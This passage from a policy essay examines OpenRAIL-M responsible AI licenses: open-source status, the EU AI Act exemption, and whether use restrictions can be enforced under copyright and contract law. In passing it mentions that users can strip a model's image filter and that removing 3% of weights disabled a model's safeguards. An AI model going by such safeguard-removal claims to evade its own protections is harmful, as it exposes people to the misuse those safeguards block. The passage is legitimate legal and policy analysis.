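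The FSF rejects both the restrictions and the idea that they make a model ethical. In an April 2026 post, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it called RAILs "nonfree and unethical" and added that they don't require developers to release the training data, training settings or source code that users need to control their own computing. The second complaint is accurate, but it also applies to MIT and Apache 2.0, so a model whose weights are available under Apache 2.0 can be just as hard to study.

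### Whether the prefix "Open" misleads

The name is accurate by the drafters' definition of "Open", which covers price and relicensing but not what the model may be used for. Whether it misleads depends on what people assume when they see an OpenRAIL tag on a model page without reading the definition.

Sid Sijbrandij (2023), in *AI weights are not open "source"*, reported that people commonly called RAIL models open source. Sijbrandij, a cofounder of GitLab, proposed calling the license "EthicalRAIL-M" and the models "Ethical Weights", reserving "Open Weights" for models that anyone can use for any purpose. The description of the 2023 webinar confusingly gives Llama 2 as an example of a project under an "open responsible AI" license, although Llama 2 isn't an OpenRAIL by the drafters' own definition.

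Critics call it "openwashing" when a company uses the word "open" to gain credit that its license terms don't deserve. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) reports that Meta and OpenAI face this charge because of their restrictive licenses and selective release of model components. The charge fits the OpenRAIL drafters badly, since they say their licenses aren't open source.

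In the Sonar article, Villa agreed that the licenses fail the Open Source Definition and predicted that companies needing absolute freedom over their infrastructure would try to reject them. He still considered them open "in several colloquial senses" because they encourage collaboration and result in tools that most people can use and modify. For nonlawyers, he proposed a test of whether real people are doing real work together around the project. Stable Diffusion passed it easily, as volunteers were already making the model faster and reducing its memory use. But Villa warned that cryptocurrency had also produced lively communities, on dangerously flawed legal premises. The test measures whether a license has kept collaborators away so far, but it doesn't help a hospital determine whether it may use the model.

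Several other names are available. The webinar summary mentions "responsible source" but doesn't identify who suggested it. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* describes an existing movement whose licenses limit freedom 0 to prevent unethical uses. The preferred term in *Civil Software Licenses* is "civil open source". A name with "ethical" would avoid confusion with open source but would assume that the restrictions are ethical, which the FSF denies. "Responsible source" has a milder form of the same problem and doesn't suit weights, which aren't source code.

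OSI has little power to settle the matter. Mitchell (2024) observed in *OSI AI* that social disapproval gave OSI hardly any leverage over AI companies when new technology and new money were at stake. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many people also use "open weight" loosely, for any model they can download, whatever its license.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the label "open" can affect a developer's legal duties. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. Exempt providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and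 a public summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licenses count as open. Under paragraph 80, a license should allow use "without any restrictions" except those on attribution and on the terms of redistribution. On its own, that would exclude every OpenRAIL. But paragraph 84 lets licensors add "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications or domains that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and objective and do not unfairly target particular users. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include research-only licenses, bans on redistribution and thresholds based on the number of users. Llama's license has a user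 threshold, but OpenRAIL-M contains none of these terms.

A license could therefore count as free and open-source under the AI Act and still fail OSI's definition. Whether OpenRAIL-M qualifies under the Act depends on its individual clauses, and the Commission doesn't name any license in this passage. The bans on exploiting minors and on discrimination seem to fit paragraph 84 well. A regulator could find the BigScience ban on all medical advice disproportionate. The duty to obey all applicable law could also be a problem, because it isn't limited to any application or domain. BigCode's narrower wording on medicine and policing would probably be easier to justify, but its license includes the same general duty. If one excessive clause disqualifies the whole license, both versions could fail.

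Few of the people who publish models under OpenRAIL tags need the exemption. Someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. The question matters mainly to organizations that train large models from scratch, and those that want certainty about the exemption can choose Apache 2.0.

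## Whether the use restrictions can be enforced

A developer who wants to stop a forbidden use through an OpenRAIL-M license needs five things to be true:

1. The developer has a legal right in the weights, or the user has agreed to a contract.
2. The restrictions bind the person who misuses the model, who may have got it from someone else.
3. Somebody is both entitled and willing to sue.
4. That somebody finds out about the misuse.
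5. A court can order something the misuser cares about.

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine most of these points under US law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They conclude that many open-weight licenses with responsible-use restrictions are probably unenforceable. The lawyer Kate Downing had already questioned whether such licenses could be enforced in a 2023 post that they cite, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*.

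### Copyright in the weights

An ordinary software license depends on the programmer's copyright in the code. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2023 the Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Training a model seems similar, since developers choose the data and the method while an automated process sets billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a formula for turning inputs into outputs.

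One objection is that courts treat verbatim copying of object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, as infringement even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies its weights verbatim. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, while nobody writes weights. The distinction is reasonable, but it is still a prediction about what courts will do. Henderson and Lemley also extend the Copyright Office's reasoning to weights, though the Office was discussing model outputs.

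A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection and argue that the model contains it. But most developers scraped that data from other people's websites, and AI companies facing copyright suits tend to deny that their models store their training data. The software that runs the model is more likely to be protected by copyright, but users can usually replace it. Software copyright is an especially weak basis for enforcing OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions, because the license exempts the accompanying code from them.

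Villa had already reached a similar view in his Sonar article. He saw some creativity in choosing the training parameters, but thought the resulting model was closer to data than to creative expression. If someone accused him of violating the license, his first defense would probably be "I don't need a license at all". Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts under Canadian and EU law, so BigScience might do no better in a European court.

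### Breaking a condition and breaking a promise

If weights do have copyright, what the licensor can sue for depends on whether a restriction is a condition or a promise. Suppose a license lets people copy a program on condition that they keep the author's name on it. Someone who removes the name no longer has permission to copy, so the author can sue for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open-source license. If keeping the name is only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, someone who removes it still has permission to copy but has broken a contract. Contract damages normally compensate the other side for what it lost, and a research group that gives its model away loses little money when a stranger uses it to write fake news.

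BigScience's irrevocable grant makes it harder to argue that a forbidden use ends the permission. BigCode's conditional grant gives a licensor a better case for infringement, but the conditional wording may not be enough. Henderson and Lemley explain that only limits tied directly to the copyright grant support an infringement suit, and the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states has required a link between the condition and the licensor's rights under copyright. A licensor would have to show how a forbidden use such as harassment relates to copying the weights. The licensor could argue that running a model involves copying it, but that argument would turn almost any rule about using software into a copyright condition.

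If weights have no copyright, the condition has no effect, because nobody needs the permission it limits. BigCode's statement that its license is also a contract then matters more.

### Whether there is a contract, and whether it survives

US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that a company merely posts on its site. Meta and Stability AI now require a click before people can download certain models from the official pages. However, according to Henderson and Lemley, other people regularly re-upload these models with the terms changed or missing, and one outside website offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page. In 2024, a federal court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data, because the company could do so without logging in. Someone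 who downloads an unofficial copy of a model without agreeing to any terms could make a similar argument.

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable because of a doctrine called preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that would recreate rights copyright grants or deliberately withholds. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, unlike a right that applies to everyone. In 2022, another appeals court refused to let the lyrics website Genius use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions, since Genius did not own the lyrics. A California judge went further in 2024, ruling against the social network X because its terms would create a "private copyright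 system" over posts it did not own.

Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable than clauses that forbid competitors from training on a model's outputs. A ban on impersonation protects a person's privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not protect. They expect that some highly specific terms, far removed from copying, could survive, while vague ones would face more scrutiny. By that test, the clauses on impersonation and medical advice look stronger than restriction (a), which requires users to obey every law and would let a developer sue a user for infringing somebody else's copyright.

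The pass-on requirement may be more vulnerable than any of the use restrictions in Attachment A, because it regulates the distribution of copies and derivatives, which copyright law also regulates. A court could therefore enforce the ban on impersonation against someone who had agreed to it but refuse to enforce the duty to impose it on others.

Developers are unlikely to do better under other laws. Some models come with a filter that blocks sexual images, and users can remove it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing the filter counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the developer has already given the user the whole model. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the relevant part of the act merely by misusing something they have permission to access.

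### How far the terms travel

Unlike copyright, which applies even to people who have never seen the license, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright does not protect a model, an OpenRAIL-M license has to work as a chain of separate agreements, and if one person republishes the model without the terms, the people who get it from that person have not agreed to them. The original developer might have a claim against whoever dropped the terms, but that is little help against someone who gets a later copy and misuses it. Villa also pointed out that a large company with the source code and enough money can retrain the model from scratch, and it is unclear how a license on the old weights could bind that company.

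License drift, the loss of terms as people modify and republish models, appears to be common. In the largest study discussed here, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected license information on 1.6 million models but followed only popular ones into software. They searched Python files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude projects that only mentioned a model in a comment, they analyzed the structure of the code and looked for commands that run models. This left about 136,000 code repositories that used 6,999 of the models.

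The researchers then compared the license of each model with the licenses in the repository. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository license, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the researchers' compatibility rules. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had a machine-learning-specific license and the repository had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licenses led to a repository license of the same kind.

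These figures are limited evidence about OpenRAIL-M, partly because the machine-learning category is wider than RAIL. It included 114,797 models in April 2025, while the count by McDuff and colleagues a month later implies about 78,600 RAIL models. The conflict rate also depends heavily on the rules used. Jewitt and colleagues wrote theirs to include the duties in machine-learning licenses. Only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same kind of link had conflicts under two older sets of rules, which probably miss real problems because they were designed for ordinary software.

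The new rules may also overcount violations. They expect an application to include the model's original license terms even if its own code has a different license. But many programs contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when run. In that case, the programmer's MIT license covers the code, and the programmer may not have distributed the model at all, so it isn't clear that the pass-on requirement applies. It would apply if the programmer put a copy of the weights in the repository or offered the model as a hosted service. The study doesn't distinguish between these cases.

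A missing license also doesn't prove that anyone used the model for something forbidden, and most of these repositories could be harmless. But the study suggests that many people who build on an application will see a permissive license and no mention of the restrictions, which makes it harder to argue that they agreed to them. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a different license for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts at this stage.

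### Who can sue, and who has tried

In Mitchell's example, a man is harassed with a company's improved version of a BigScience model. The company has the most direct contract with the harasser. BigScience could sue for infringement if it owns copyright in what the harasser copied. The victim has no contract with anyone, but he might persuade a court that the license was meant to benefit people like him. Mitchell compares this to the Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy did not write the software in Vizio's televisions, but it bought some of the televisions and argues that this entitles it to enforce the software's license.

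Mitchell thinks better drafting could solve much of this. A license could state that victims may enforce the restrictions. It could also require companies that redistribute a model to enforce their terms and to report suspected violations to the original developer. Villa suggested borrowing the third-party enforcement clause from the Cryptographic Autonomy License, a software license. Such clauses would clarify who can sue under the contract, but they couldn't bind a harasser who never agreed to it.

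Developers have shown little interest in suing. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no model creator had gone to court for damages or an injunction over responsible-use terms. They considered this significant because there were obvious test cases. Many people had used Stable Diffusion to make nonconsensual sexual images, although its license forbids harassment and several related harms. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued website operators over such images under California's unfair competition law.

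In their account, the closest an open-model developer has come to enforcement is Meta's attempt to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model in March 2023. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites, then gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. The dispute was about who could have the weights, so it did not test a restriction on their use.

Cost is one explanation, but Henderson and Lemley don't find it convincing for some of the richest companies in the world. They think these companies may fear the consequences of either outcome in court. An AI company that wins a case enforcing its terms of service strengthens the position of every website whose terms forbid scraping for AI training. If it loses, it may help establish a precedent against terms of service generally. This explanation fits Meta or Google better than the university groups that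 RAILs were supposed to help, for which legal fees are probably reason enough not to sue.

### Finding out about misuse

Running a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues, who include members of the RAIL Initiative, acknowledge that tools for tracking adherence to the licenses are "severely lacking". They warn that without such tools, cynicism about the licenses could grow and violations could become more common.

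Automated scanners can find code that uses a RAIL model but are less able to tell what the code is for. McDuff and colleagues therefore propose combining technical and social methods. Fingerprints hidden in a model could help identify its descendants, and watermarks could help trace text or images back to it. A public forum could collect complaints, as forums for open-source software already do. These methods would help most with restrictions on visible conduct, such as publishing machine-generated content without a label, and less with restrictions that require proof of intent. A watermark can show which model generated a false story, but not whether the person who published it meant to harm anyone.

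McDuff and colleagues also expect some developers to give up on tracking and try to make their models perform badly in forbidden areas. Users can often undo such measures when a model's weights are open. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards. They also report that commercial models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice that the companies' terms restricted, so even developers that control access do not build a safeguard for every rule they write.

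Companies that host a model can detect misuse more easily than developers who only release the weights. They can look at what customers do and close accounts, although this means reading material that may be confidential. OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, without going to court. An OpenRAIL-M license gives a host similar grounds to act, because the host has to include the use restrictions in its own terms. The developer of the weights still depends on the host to enforce them, and a banned customer can download the model and run it elsewhere.

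### Hospitals and serial harassers

Even if the legal problems disappeared, some restrictions would probably work better than others. In his Sonar article, Villa expects the ban on medical advice to have some effect, because hospitals, device makers and national health systems employ large compliance teams. These organizations may look for loopholes, but they will at least try to appear to comply. He expects the ban on harassment to be "completely ineffective", since serial harassers don't read license agreements and already ignore laws with harsher penalties. Mitchell adds that a successful lawsuit can recover only what the defendant has. A developer who sues someone with no money may win only an order to stop, and still has to pay the lawyers.

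The restrictions are most likely to influence careful institutions, whose uses may well be beneficial, and least likely to influence people who intend harm. Henderson and Lemley consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society, particularly if many licenses include them. If a hospital abandoned a useful, well-tested diagnostic aid because of an OpenRAIL-M license, the restriction would have been effective, but patients might be worse off. BigCode's narrower clause on medical advice avoids much of this problem.

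Villa suggested that drafters treat criminals and companies differently. He thought criminal law was a much better tool than a license for dealing with criminals once a model was public. A license could require companies to be open about how they use a model, which would help regulators. He also pointed out that criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more pages of court decisions interpreting them, and that a one-page list of restrictions cannot address the same conduct without banning too much in some places and too little in others.

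### The case for licenses that nobody litigates

Defenders can accept most of these objections because their argument doesn't require many lawsuits. The Conversation presents OpenRAILs as only part of the answer to AI misuse, one that adapts a tool developers already have. The drafters expected large companies to comply to avoid litigation, and companies might do so even where they would probably win in court. Mitchell, who criticizes the drafting, agrees that a credible threat of legal action "can work surprisingly well as deterrent" against people who can be identified and held to account. Muñoz Ferrandis hopes that use restrictions will become a norm, which depends more on what developers expect of each other than on what judges decide.

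Some evidence suggests that license terms may influence people even when the law would not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even if it is unenforceable. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they note that machine learning researchers tend to take such terms seriously. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google over the use of ChatGPT data to train a competing model, though Google denied using it. That example concerns a ban on competition. None of this evidence measures whether an OpenRAIL-M license reduced any particular kind of harm.

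The same deterrent effect can also discourage good-faith research. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to bypass safety measures and make no exception for such research, so a cautious researcher may decide not to test the model while a malicious user goes ahead. Policymakers may also rely on licenses too much. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning of a violation. If the weights are already public and the license is unenforceable, revoking it may change nothing.

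Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Statutes apply to people who never agreed to a license, and they come from a political process instead of a company's legal department. Many of the worst uses, including child sexual abuse material and defamation, are already illegal in many places. But they note that in the United States, the First Amendment could prevent lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation. A private license could forbid those uses if courts were willing to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley therefore favor enforcing some narrow responsible-use terms, but advise developers and governments not to depend on these terms.
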